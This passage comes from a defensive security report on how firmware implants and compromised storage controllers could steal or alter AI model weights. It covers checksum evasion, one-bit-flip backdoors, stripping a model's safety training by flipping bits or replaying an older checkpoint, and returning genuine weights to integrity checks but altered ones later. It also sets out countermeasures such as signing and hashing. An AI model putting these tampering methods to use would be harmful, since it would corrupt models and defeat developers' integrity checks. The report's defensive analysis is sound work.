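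These guides show what the manufacturers recommend or permit, but not how most AI clusters run, which probably varies. A cloud provider that assigns whole GPUs to customers' virtual machines needs the IOMMU to keep those customers apart. A company that runs its own training jobs directly on the servers has more reason to choose passthrough or relax ACS, because it gains speed and may trust everything in the machine.

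Linux can apply ACS settings to individual devices, so an administrator may be able to allow direct traffic between a GPU and its network card while keeping the SSDs behind the IOMMU. A startup drive that doesn't use GPUDirect could sit under a different switch. Drives that use GPUDirect Storage are harder to isolate, because they are set up specifically to access GPU memory directly.

Confidential virtual machines offer another barrier, since devices cannot use DMA on their encrypted memory. The machine copies data through a shared area instead. In tests by Sommer and colleagues using the standard Linux storage software, confidential machines reached at most 77 percent of an ordinary virtual machine's read speed and 90 percent of its write speed. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a device use the protected memory directly after it proves its identity and firmware through attestation. Few commercial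 products support it yet. An SSD admitted this way would regain the access that a malicious drive needs, so its attestation would have to be trustworthy.

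## Storage arrays, whose controllers see whole files

AI clusters usually keep checkpoints and other shared data on storage arrays. An array contains many drives and the computers that manage them and serve their contents over a network. The industry also calls these computers controllers, so this report calls them "controller computers" to distinguish them from the processor inside a drive. An implant in one of an array's drives can access much less than an implant in a laptop's only drive, but an attacker who takes over a controller computer can access almost everything the array stores.

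### The layers between a server and a drive

When a training server saves a file to an array, the data travels over Ethernet, InfiniBand or Fibre Channel (a type of network built for storage) to a controller computer. This is often an ordinary server running Linux or a similar operating system, and its software determines where the data goes. It passes the data to a host adapter, a card that connects one computer to many drives, or to a RAID controller, a card that also divides data between the drives and protects it against the failure of one of them. In some arrays, the controller computer's software divides and protects the data instead.

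Some arrays serve files, so their software handles each file's name, owner and contents. Others serve numbered blocks, as if the whole array were one drive, and leave the file system to the training server. Code on a block array's controller would have to work out which blocks belong to which file, but it would have access to all the blocks. Lustre, a file system common on large clusters, can spread one file over several storage servers. An attacker might then need to compromise more than one server, although servers that run the same software usually have the same flaws.

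The adapter cards between a server and its drives run their own firmware. A Broadcom user guide covers a family of adapters that accept SAS, SATA and NVMe drives, including the 9670-24i, which can connect directly to up to 24 NVMe drives. The RAID models keep recent writes in memory. If the power fails, capacitors keep the card running long enough to copy those writes to flash on the card, and an implant there might be able to store its own data in that flash.

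An NVMe drive behind such a card exchanges data with the card, which may prevent the drive from attacking host memory through DMA as the eNVMe device did. But the card itself has DMA access to host memory, so its firmware has to be trustworthy.

| Layer | Data it handles | What hidden code there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Numbered blocks, usually a small part of each large file | Its own blocks |
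| Host adapter | All blocks for the drives connected to it | Any of those blocks |
| RAID controller | Complete volumes and their parity | Data and parity together |
| Controller computer | Complete volumes or named files | Data, parity, checksums and access logs |
| Storage network | Requests and data in transit | Traffic, unless the two ends encrypt or authenticate it |

### A 1 TB file on 24 drives

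Suppose an array splits a 1 TB file into 1 MB pieces and distributes them in turn across 24 drives, a method called striping. The first piece goes to drive 1, the second to drive 2, and the 25th to drive 1 again. Each drive receives about 42 GB, or 4 percent of the file, but never more than 1 MB in a row, because the next 23 MB are on other drives.

An implant in drive 1 could still find small items, because a private key or even several hundred pages of text can fit inside one piece. It might also learn its drive's place in the array, because Linux's software RAID writes a description of the array on every member drive. But it could not assemble a large file from the pieces on drive 1 alone, a limitation Zaddach also pointed out.

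Arrays usually add parity, which lets them survive a failed drive. In the simplest form, the array calculates one parity piece for every 23 pieces of data and stores it on the remaining drive, which changes with each row of pieces. Each drive then holds about 42 GB of the file and nearly 2 GB of parity. Parity also helps a thief slightly, because any 23 drives are now enough to rebuild the whole file.

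### What happens when one drive lies

For each bit position, parity records whether the number of ones across the data drives is odd. If three data drives hold 1011, 0110 and 1100, the parity is 0001. When the second drive fails, the array can calculate the missing 0110 from the other three values.

This works because the array can identify the failed drive. Suppose instead that the second drive keeps running and returns 0111. In normal operation most arrays read only the data, not the parity, so the array accepts the false value. A periodic check that recalculates the parity would get 0000 instead of the stored 0001, which reveals an error but not which of the four drives caused it. If an administrator has Linux's software RAID repair the mismatch, it writes new parity to match the data, which erases the evidence. Many large arrays keep two parity pieces per row, which are enough to identify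 a single wrong drive, but the standard Linux check does not use them for this.

A checksum stored apart from the data solves the problem. When the array writes the three pieces, it calculates a checksum over all of them and saves it in the file system's index. On the next read, the false 0111 produces a different checksum. The array can then assume that each drive in turn is wrong, rebuild that drive's piece from the parity and check again. Rebuilding the first drive's piece gives 1010, and the checksum still doesn't match. Rebuilding the second gives 0110, the checksum matches, and the array returns the correct data.

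Storing the checksum separately from the data matters because a drive that held both could return an old version of each, and the two would match.

An array that made this check would have stopped the web-forum attack that Zaddach and colleagues built. It would have found that the block with the stolen data did not match its checksum and restored the visitor's original comment, so the attacker would not have received the data. The administrator might have noticed an error on one drive, but it would have looked like ordinary wear.

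A more careful attacker could get past many checksums, because they are meant to catch accidental errors. ZFS, a file system that many storage servers use, computes its checksums from simple running sums by default. Ceph, which spreads storage over many servers, uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). In both, the effect of a change on the checksum depends only on the change and its position, not on the rest of the data, so an implant could choose several changes within its own piece whose effects cancel out. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with the cryptographic hash SHA-256, which ZFS can use instead.

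### What happens when the controller computer lies

A checksum calculated inside the array can't detect tampering by the computer that calculates it. If a compromised controller computer alters a file arriving from a training server, it will calculate the parity and checksum from the altered version. The drives then store what they received, and every later check succeeds. The computer could also store the file correctly and alter it when it is read back, after the checksum has been verified.

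Someone outside the array has to make the comparison, for example with a hash or signature that the training server attaches to a model file before sending it.

File systems used for AI training check different things by default, but none of the defaults below would detect a controller computer that altered files before storing them.

| File system | Checksums on file data by default |
|---|---|
| ext4 and XFS, the usual Linux file systems | None, although both protect their own index records |
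| ZFS | Yes, stored apart from the data |
| Ceph | Yes, usually stored on the same drive as the data |
| Lustre | On network transfers, and on stored data only if its servers use ZFS |
| IBM Storage Scale | Only with IBM's own RAID software |

When a training server writes a file to Lustre, it calculates a network checksum before sending the data, and the storage server verifies it on arrival. When the training server later reads the file, the storage server calculates a new checksum from whatever data it is about to send. The check therefore detects network faults but would miss changes the storage server made to the data before calculating the new checksum.

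### RAID controllers and host adapters

No public report describes an implant in the firmware of a RAID controller or host adapter. The NSA's IRATEMONK tool did not support computers with RAID hardware. Such a card would be a good hiding place because it handles data from many drives and its firmware would survive an ordinary reinstallation of the operating system. The lack of known cases may therefore partly reflect how rarely anyone checks.

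The published flaws in these products mostly concern the software around the card. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV23-628)* (12 October 2023) listed five HPE RAID controllers with critical vulnerabilities. A Government of British Columbia notice (2023) about the same bulletin places the vulnerabilities in MegaRAID Storage Administrator, the program used to manage the cards. Dell's *DSA-2023-263* similarly concerns the management application for MegaRAID cards in its workstations. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a 2023 flaw that exposed encryption keys to any local user of a Linux computer through the RAID controller's web interface.

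A later, less serious flaw affects the PowerEdge RAID Controller S160, which is a software RAID product despite its name. Dell's *DSA-2025-066* rates the flaw 4.6 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could exploit it only with high privileges on the server itself.

None of these flaws gave an attacker a complete method for putting code in a card's firmware. An attacker who controls the server could instead try the normal update tool, and whether that works depends largely on whether the card checks firmware signatures.

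Older cards accepted firmware from other brands. marcan (2016), in *Crossflashing the Fujitsu D2607*, explained that the manufacturer LSI used the same chip in expensive RAID cards and simple host adapters, and published a tool meant to put any brand's firmware on any card with that chip. This shows that an owner could replace the firmware completely without the brand's cooperation, but it doesn't prove that the cards would have run altered code, because another brand's firmware is still a manufacturer's own code.

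Broadcom's *Data Center Server Security* (2020) treats this kind of swap as an attack, along with malicious updates from a compromised server and downgrades to flawed versions. Broadcom, which by then sold the LSI product lines, said that all its current SAS adapters, RAID controllers and PCIe switches used secure boot, with the public key stored in memory that cannot be rewritten. This avoids the flaw in the Phison S11, which trusted a key supplied with the update.

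Broadcom also lets customers replace its key with their own, so the card starts only with firmware the customer has signed. This could protect a large operator if Broadcom's signing key were stolen, because the stolen key would no longer work on the operator's cards.

Most of the evidence for these protections comes from Broadcom, which sells the cards. In the forum thread *Broadcom 9500-16i ... no BIOS?*, the owner of a second-hand adapter reported that an attempt to install newer firmware failed with an error about an invalid secure hash key. That fits Broadcom's description, but one failed update doesn't show that the check would stop a skilled attacker. Meijer and van Gastel found a flaw in the permanent code of an SSD controller that defeated a similar claimed protection. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of current RAID cards.

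Cards that connect servers to a Fibre Channel network have similar features. Broadcom says its Emulex adapters verify their firmware in hardware and support attestation through SPDM.

### QSnatch and the meaning of "firmware"

Attackers have compromised storage systems many times through the controller computer. The largest well-documented case is QSnatch, malware for small network storage devices made by the Taiwanese company QNAP. *Potential Legacy Risk from Malware Targeting QNAP NAS Devices*, a July 2020 joint alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its UK counterpart, counted about 62,000 infected devices worldwide in mid-June of that year, including 7,600 in the United States and 3,900 in the United Kingdom. It identified two campaigns, one from early 2014 to mid-2017 and another from late 2018 until at least late 2019.

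Finland's national cyber security centre had helped to uncover the second campaign. Its monitoring service recorded a jump of about 200 reports on 11 October 2019. The reports first appeared to show Windows malware, although QNAP devices do not run Windows. The centre later put infections at 100,000 or more. The American and British count came later and may not have included devices that owners had already cleaned, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

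QSnatch installed a fake administrator login page that recorded passwords and passed them on to the real page. It gave the attackers remote access and stole a fixed list of files that included system settings and logs. CISA did not report wholesale theft of the owners' documents, but attackers with this much control could have copied any file on the device.

Both agencies reported that the attackers injected code into the device's firmware, but a storage device's "firmware" usually means its whole operating system, which the manufacturer supplies as one package. NCSC-FI found that the malware changed startup scripts and scheduled tasks, blocked updates and stopped QNAP's malware remover from running. A full factory reset removed the malware but also erased all the stored data. QSnatch therefore persisted in ordinary system software, and neither agency described any change to the firmware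 of the drives inside.

QSnatch blocked updates by redirecting a QNAP device's requests for them, much as a drive implant could discard genuine firmware. The owner could remove QSnatch by resetting the device, but a reset would not remove an implant from a drive.

### The Dell RecoverPoint attacks

A more recent case involved RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, Dell software for larger organisations that keeps copies of virtual machines so they can be restored after a failure. In *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) reported on 17 February that a group with suspected links to China had been exploiting a flaw in the software since at least mid-2024. Dell confirmed the same day, in *DSA-2026-079*, that it had received a report of "limited active exploitation", and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

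The flaw was a fixed administrator password that Dell had left in the software. Anyone who knew it could log in to a management program over the network, upload a malicious application and run commands with full control of the system. Ukhanov and colleagues, who work mostly for Google's security company Mandiant, found the password while investigating several RecoverPoint systems that were already communicating with the attackers' servers. They could not establish how the group had first entered the victims' networks.

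The group installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and, in September 2025, began replacing it with a newer one, GRIMBOLT, which is harder to analyse. Both survived restarts because the attackers had added a line to a legitimate script that runs at startup. The script is again ordinary system software, so an investigator with a copy of the disk could find the change, and Mandiant explains where to look in its report.

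The attackers also moved from the storage software into the victims' VMware systems, where they created temporary network connections on existing virtual machines and used them to reach other internal services. Mandiant's account does not describe the group altering or copying the data that RecoverPoint protected, although the product holds copies of it. RecoverPoint is an addition to a storage system, not the array itself, so the case is only indirect evidence about arrays. It does show that a capable espionage group could use storage software for well over a year before anyone disclosed the flaw, without writing firmware.

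### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late October 2026, Synology, another Taiwanese maker of small storage devices, warned that criminals were encrypting its customers' files and demanding ransoms. According to The Hacker News' *Synology NAS Devices Targeted in Ransomware Attacks Exploiting Patched DSM Flaw* (2026), the attackers were using a flaw that the company had patched in December 2024. Customers reported infections with ransomware called C3RB3R, which encrypts everything except 27 directories and certain file types that it skips to keep the device running.

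A compromised array is much easier to examine than a drive implant. Tom's Hardware's *Tech whiz's internet-accessible Synology NAS gets bit by ransomware attack* describes how one victim moved the disks to another computer and read the logs and system files. This worked because Synology uses Linux's standard software RAID. The evidence pointed to one of the flaws patched in 2024. The method depends on the drives returning what they actually store.

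QNAP devices came under attack at about the same time through Plex Media Server, an application for streaming films and music. TechRadar's *QNAP says more NAS devices hit in worrying Plex2Shell malware attacks* (2026) reported that attackers chained four flaws to gain full control of devices, which they mostly used to install cryptocurrency miners and software for routing other people's traffic. QNAP said the flaws were not in its own operating system.

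| Case | Known period | Where the attackers' code ran |
|---|---|---|
| QSnatch on QNAP devices | 2014–2017 and 2018–2019 | System software, with altered startup scripts |
| Dell RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines | Mid-2024 to at least September 2025 | System software, with an altered startup script |
| Ransomware on Synology devices | Autumn 2026 | System software, with no firmware change reported |
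| QNAP devices running Plex | Autumn 2026 | System software, with no firmware change reported |

Three of these cases involve devices for homes and small offices, many of them exposed to the internet. An AI company's main storage should be on an internal network and is unlikely to have a film-streaming program installed. But its controller computers also run a lot of general-purpose software, any part of which may have a flaw. TechRadar's *PHP security issues could also threaten your NAS device* gives an example from October 2026, when several manufacturers had to prepare updates because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language included in their products.

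Data-centre storage products have also had serious flaws. Launchpad's *CVE 2020-7138* describes one that could let a remote attacker run code with elevated privileges on HPE's Nimble arrays. *Dell Urges Fast Action on 10.0 Flaws Threatening Enterprise Storage* (Gonzales, October 2026) reports two maximum-severity flaws in Dell's Container Storage Modules, which connect clusters of containerised programs to Dell arrays. These flaws could expose credentials and give an attacker control of the connected storage.

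Attackers have also reached the network between servers and storage arrays. NVD's *CVE-2025-1976* (2025) records a code-injection flaw in Fabric OS, the operating system of Brocade's Fibre Channel switches. CISA added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited on 28 April 2025 and set a 19 May deadline for fixing it. A compromised switch could copy or disrupt unencrypted traffic, but the listing does not describe what the attackers did with the switches they compromised.

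### Whether controller computers are worth more than drives

A controller computer is far more useful than a drive to an attacker who wants to copy or alter whole files. It has the complete file, often with its name, and can produce matching parity and checksums for an altered version. It already has a network connection, whereas a drive needs help from the host to get data out. The attacker can use ordinary programming tools and published flaws without adapting code to each drive model. Taking the 1 TB file from the drives would require implants in at least 23 of them and a way to combine the pieces.

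For an attacker, the advantage of a drive is that an implant there is much harder to find and remove than one on the controller computer. Each of the cases above left traces in files that investigators knew how to read. Administrators can also examine a controller computer's disk, reinstall its software and change its passwords, but an implant in a drive could survive these measures. It could also destroy data, and if many drives carried it, their failures could exceed what parity can repair.

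If the array encrypts data before writing it to the drives, an implant in a drive cannot read the data, but a compromised controller computer can. If the training server encrypts the data before sending it to the array, neither the implant nor the controller computer can read it.

An attacker might combine the two advantages by infecting a controller computer's boot drive. The system files are usually on a single drive or a mirrored pair, so striping does not break them up. An implant in the drive's firmware could supply an altered program at startup and retake the computer each time an administrator cleaned it. Secure boot and encryption would make this much harder, and no public case involves such an attack. All the known attackers got what they wanted from the system software alone, so controller computers are probably a likelier target than drives as long as flaws in that software are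 easier to find than a way into drive firmware.

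## Whether an implant could alter stored model weights

An implant could change the model weights on its drive if nothing outside the drive checks them. Breaking the model would be fairly easy, but giving it a hidden behaviour would be much harder. The attacker would need a copy of the model to work out which weights to change, and the implant would have to find those weights among millions of numbered blocks. Researchers have shown that changing one bit of a model can be enough, but they changed weights in a computer's memory or edited them directly, and none of the experiments below used a drive.

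### From GPU memory to the drive and back

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the path of a checkpoint through a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Sixty of the servers trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, recorded 523 checkpoints over 55 days in late 2025.

For most of the run, the cluster saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes. The GPUs paused briefly while each server copied its share of the weights and training state from GPU memory into a staging buffer in the server's main memory. The server then sent the data over a dedicated network to a shared storage system. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, and Lablup estimates that saving it took 18 seconds.

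When a run restarted, each server read about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data from storage into its page cache, where Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and then copied the model into its GPUs. Loading took 33 minutes on average.

The staging buffer is in memory, so the checkpoint never passed through the training servers' own drives, and an implant would have had to be in a drive inside the storage system. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes a longer path used by other clusters, in which the checkpoint goes through storage in each server before reaching the shared file system. An implant in one of those local drives would have access to that server's whole share of the checkpoint.

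Both SSDs and hard drives store checkpoints. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the engineers who trained the Apertus model sent its checkpoints to hard drives because these large, continuous writes did not need an SSD's speed. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes ByteCheckpoint, a system that keeps new checkpoints on SSDs and moves them to hard drives after the developers evaluate them.

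An implant could alter a checkpoint as it is written, while it is stored, or when a server reads it. Altering it on reading would suit an attacker best, because most checkpoints are saved in case of a failure and never loaded again. Lablup analysed 20 restarts from a period that produced 523 checkpoints. Larger clusters restart more often. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

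### What an implant would have to recognise

An implant could pick out checkpoints by their size and regular timing, but it would then have to find the weights inside them. In the Solar Open run, a checkpoint took up 1.3 TB for 102 billion parameters, or almost 13 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so most of the checkpoint was probably training state, such as the running averages used to adjust each weight. An implant that changed a block at random would probably miss the weights.

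Training software typically writes each GPU's share of a checkpoint as a separate file, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), and a large run can produce hundreds or thousands of files for each checkpoint. Some formats, such as safetensors, start each file with a header that lists the groups of weights and their positions. An implant that could interpret the header could calculate where a particular weight should be. But striping in a storage array might put the header on one drive and the weight on another.

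A finished model would be an easier target than a checkpoint from an ongoing training run. Its weights no longer change, and a server running the model may keep a complete copy on its own SSD and read it at every start. If the developer has published the model, the attacker can study the same file in advance.

### How much one bit can change

Computers usually store a weight as a floating-point number, which consists of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, show what happens to the number 0.75, stored in 32 bits, when one bit changes:

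| Changed bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| A high bit of the mantissa | 0.875 |

Most research on such changes concerns Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. The attacker usually runs a program on the same machine as the model. Rowhammer affects memory, not storage, but a changed weight has the same effect on the model whether the error began in memory or on a drive.

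### Crashes and broken models

A weight that becomes infinite or invalid can make the program fail, which during training could look like an ordinary fault. Lablup estimates that runs on its cluster ended abnormally about once every 56 hours, and the 23 failures it examined lost almost an hour of training each on average. An implant that corrupted every checkpoint as the cluster loaded it could waste much more time, and engineers would probably suspect the GPUs, the network or their own software first.

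A model can also keep running but become useless. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU running image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Four other models failed just as badly. Flips in the mantissa had almost no effect.

These were the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight. The average loss of accuracy passed 99 percent only after eight attempts, so one enormous weight does not always ruin a model.

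Lin and colleagues ran their tests with the GPU's memory error correction turned off. If it had been on, it would have repaired their single-bit flips. *GPUThor* (2026) presents a stronger attack on GPUs with error correction turned on. Error correction would not help against a drive that returned altered weights, because the weights would already be wrong when they reached memory.

Single bits can also disable language models. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for bits that would ruin a model while keeping the changed weight within the normal range for its layer. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25 percent. These are some of their results for models with 16-bit weights:

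| Model | Score before | Score after one flip | Damaging bits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68% | 0% | 52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 40 |

A score so far below guessing suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The researchers tested each model on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs, but a fall from 77 percent to zero is too large to be chance. Models with 8-bit whole-number weights were somewhat harder to break. When the researchers changed only those weights, flipping a single bit broke the model in 11 of 14 tests.

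Qwen3-14B's weights contain about 237 billion bits, and the search found 40 that could each disable the model if flipped. There may be others, since the method examined only the most promising candidates. Still, an implant that flipped one bit at random would be very unlikely to hit any of the 40, and would be more likely to disable the model by overwriting a large area.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) makes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, generate text endlessly. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that one flip can make a model tend to repeat the same string whatever the input. Users would notice either problem quickly, and the operator would probably reload or replace the model.

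### Answers that get quietly worse

An attacker might prefer to make a model slightly less accurate without anyone noticing, but there is less evidence that this is possible than that a model can be made to fail completely. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, describe an earlier method called SilentStriker, which makes a language model give fluent but wrong answers. But Guo and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which flipping only the sign bits of weights caused no obvious loss of performance.

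Many small changes to the weights seem to have no effect, but a few severely damage the model. An attacker who wanted a moderate effect would have to choose carefully which weights to change and test the result on a copy of the model.

Developers often evaluate a new checkpoint soon after saving it, so an attacker could design the implant to return the genuine weights at first and altered ones weeks later. The evaluation scores would be accurate for the original weights, but the servers would by then be loading different ones.

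### A hidden behaviour chosen in advance

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Li and colleagues backdoored image-recognition models by flipping one bit, a method they call OneFlip. On average, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6 percent of images with the trigger, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 percent.

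OneFlip changes a weight in the model's last layer, where each weight connects a feature of the image to a possible answer. In the researchers' example, flipping one bit raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. In an ordinary image, the feature has a strength of 0.1, so it adds only 0.15 to the score for the attacker's answer. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that raises the feature's strength to 10, so the same weight adds 15 and the model chooses the attacker's answer.

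*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports similar results for another one-bit method, with an average attack success rate of 98.9 percent and no average loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *FlipVLA* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots. A small number of bit flips made the robot fail its task in 90 to 100 percent of tests when a certain object was present, and lowered its success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points when the object was absent.

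Making a language model give a specific answer takes more bit flips. Guo and colleagues used fewer than 50 to make models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families give chosen false answers to specific questions. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers unrelated questions correctly. They also cite PrisonBreak, an attack that overcame language models' safety training with fewer than 25 flips.

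All of this work assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. Before the attack, the attacker uses their own computers to search for OneFlip's weight and trigger, or for the 50 flips in a language model.

### What a drive would need to know

Drive firmware has a big advantage over Rowhammer because it can rewrite every block on the drive, so changing a thousand weights would be hardly more difficult than changing one. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier backdoor research assumed an attacker could flip any bit in memory, whereas only certain bits in a real memory chip will flip, and these differ from chip to chip.

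A controller could not run the search itself because it has far too little memory and computing power to run a large model. The attacker would have to prepare the change elsewhere and give the implant instructions for it. The implant would need a way to recognise the right block, such as a short sequence of neighbouring weights, much as the 2013 hard-drive backdoor recognised its trigger. It would also need the replacement values and would have to correct any checksum stored beside them.

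For a published model, the attacker can get everything needed from the public file. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) looks for sensitive bits in models stored as GGUF, a common format for sharing them, so its results are closer to what a drive holds. A company's modified version of a public model is harder to target because its weights have different values. Wang and colleagues tested whether bit positions chosen in a public model also matter in vision models built on it, and found that the effect varied with how they chose the bits. An implant relying on position would need the layout of the new file.

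A secret model that is still in training is the hardest to alter. Its weights change between saves, so a sequence taken from one checkpoint would probably not appear in the next. Even if the implant made the right change, later training might partly undo it. Li and colleagues suggest that a flip in the last stage of training could leave a permanent backdoor in the saved model, but an attacker would have to know when that stage had begun and have a nearly final copy of the weights.

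Striping would be less of an obstacle to changing a model than to copying one. A 1 MB piece holds more than 500,000 16-bit weights, so an implant in a single drive could flip one bit if that drive happened to hold the right piece. An array that keeps strong checksums apart from the data would detect and repair the change.

### File hashes and the second read

The simplest protection is a hash of each file, which the host must calculate before the data leaves its memory. If the host instead hashes a checkpoint after writing it to the drive and reading it back, the hash will match whatever the drive returned, including any altered weights.

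A staging buffer makes this fairly easy, because each server already has its whole share in memory before sending it. The largest shares in Lablup's cluster were about 26 GB. A modern processor core can calculate a SHA-256 hash at very roughly 1 to 2 GB per second, so one core could hash a share of that size in less than half a minute. The next checkpoint was usually more than two hours away. The operator should then keep the hash on another machine, where the implant cannot replace it.

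Loading the file safely is harder. Suppose an administrator runs a program that reads a 30 GB model from an SSD and confirms its hash, then starts the software that will run the model. That software opens the same file. If the file is still in the page cache, Linux supplies the checked copy from memory. If the server has restarted or needed that memory for something else, Linux reads the file from the SSD again.

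An implant could return the genuine file on the first read, to pass an integrity check, and an altered one on the second. It could not reliably identify which read was the check, but it could count reads or wait for a restart before altering the file. The eNVMe device altered a file on its first read, and similar firmware could do so on a later read instead.

The hash therefore has to cover the bytes that the model uses. The host can, for example, read the file into memory once, check that copy and load the model from it, provided that the drive cannot change the copy by DMA. Software that maps the file into memory needs a different check, because Linux then reads parts of the file as the program needs them and may discard them when memory runs short. A part that passed the check could later be read from the drive again. The Linux feature fs-verity keeps a tree of hashes for a read-only file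 and checks each block whenever it is read from the drive. The host only needs to get the top hash from a trusted source.

### Signed models

A company that downloads a model also needs to know that the model's hashes came from the real developer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool calculates a hash for every file in a model, lists the hashes in one record and signs the record. It works with models of any format or size.

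OpenSSF has since standardized the signature format as OpenSSF Model Signing. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, says two sites that distribute models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it.

An implant cannot produce a valid signature for altered weights without the developer's private key. The signature can therefore be stored on the same drive as the model, whereas an implant could easily replace a plain list of hashes stored there.

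Signing a model does not by itself protect against a drive that returns the correct data during verification and altered data when the model is loaded. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user verifies a model with a separate command, which reads the files and exits before the software that runs the model opens them again. An operator can avoid this second read from the drive by copying the model to a directory held in memory, then verifying and loading it there.

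Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that verification confirms a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is true only if nobody changed the model before they signed it. If an implant altered a checkpoint halfway through training and the run resumed from it, the developer would unknowingly sign a model containing whatever remained of the change. Developers therefore need to check every checkpoint they load as well as the models they release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes extending signing in this direction with tamper-proof records of a model's whole development.

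### Encryption without a check for changes

Host-side encryption stops an implant from finding a particular weight or giving it a chosen value. But the usual method, AES-XTS, does not detect changes, so the implant can still corrupt the stored weights.

AES-XTS encrypts data in 16-byte units, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights. If an implant changes one bit in an encrypted unit, all eight weights decrypt to unpredictable values, while the weights on either side remain correct. The host receives no error message. Without the key, the implant cannot read the new values, and its chance of producing eight particular values is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

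The new values would usually be extreme. Many large models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which half of all bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more. Typical weights have magnitudes well below 1. In a set of eight random patterns, at least one has about a 99 percent chance of exceeding 65,000 in magnitude and about a 3 percent chance of being infinite or invalid.

An implant could therefore probably break an encrypted model by scrambling enough units, but making the model only slightly worse would be very difficult. It could not use any of the backdoor methods, because they depend on exact changes.

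Authenticated encryption detects this kind of tampering. For each sector, the host uses a secret key to calculate a short code called a tag, and it stores the tag with the encrypted data. If the implant changes the sector, the tag no longer matches and the host reports an error.

Linux can do this by combining dm-crypt with dm-integrity. Red Hat puts the extra space at 64 bytes per sector, which is 1.6 percent of a 4 KB sector. The extra writing is a bigger drawback. On most drives, Linux has to write a journal entry, the data and the tag separately, so that a power failure cannot leave a sector with the wrong tag. Newer drives with room for the tag inside each sector can store the data and tag in one step. Sommer and colleagues found that reads can also become much slower.

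### Old data with a valid tag

Even authenticated encryption may be vulnerable to replay, in which an implant returns an old version of the data. Suppose a company stores a model on an SSD and later writes an updated version to the same numbered blocks. The SSD puts the update in fresh flash, so the implant can keep the old encrypted blocks and their tags. If it returns them on the next read, they will decrypt correctly and the tags will match, because the key and block numbers are the same.

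Replaying one sector would mix about 2,000 older weights into the new model. This would probably make little difference if the two versions were only a few hours of training apart. Replaying the whole model could be more serious, because it could restore a version from before the developer had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The attacker would not have to read or choose any weights. The implant would need enough space for the old copy, and in an array, the compromised drives would together have to hold every changed piece.

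Replay is harder when each checkpoint goes to a new location, because the older data at those block numbers may come from an unrelated file. But operators reuse space. The 523 checkpoints in Lablup's cluster, at 1.3 TB each, would have filled about 680 TB, but storage use grew by only 510 TB, which suggests that the operators deleted some.

To detect replay, the host needs a record of the current version stored outside the drive. For a checkpoint, this could be the training step and file hashes, kept in a database on another machine. A genuine but outdated checkpoint would then fail the comparison. Signed models need the same precaution because an old model's signature remains valid, so software that checks only for the right developer's signature would accept it.

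Checkpoints and finished models do not change after the host saves them, so ordinary file hashes can detect tampering and replay. The operator would still want encryption to keep the weights secret, but might not need to store a tag for every sector. Files that change constantly need a more complicated system, such as a tree of hashes whose top hash the host updates after every write and keeps somewhere safe.

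### Loading directly from a drive to a GPU

GPUDirect Storage moves data directly between storage and GPU memory, but it does not let data skip the host's encryption. The CPU normally decrypts the data, so it has to receive the data before the GPU does. NVIDIA says in an archived guide from the time of CUDA 11.4 that data cannot take the direct path if the CPU has to work on it.

Other companies' systems have the same restriction. AMD says its direct-loading software, hipFile, falls back to the ordinary path if the drive uses dm-crypt or Linux's software RAID. IBM does not support GPUDirect Storage for encrypted files in its Spectrum Scale file system and sends them through main memory, which is slower.

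The operator therefore has to choose between host-side encryption and the fastest path. A self-encrypting drive avoids this choice but does not protect the weights from an implant in the drive.

Direct loading can also bypass a file hash or model signature check. If the processor verifies the file and the GPU then loads it directly, the file is read from the drive a second time, because direct loading does not use the checked copy in the page cache. The second read gives the implant a reliable opportunity to return different weights.

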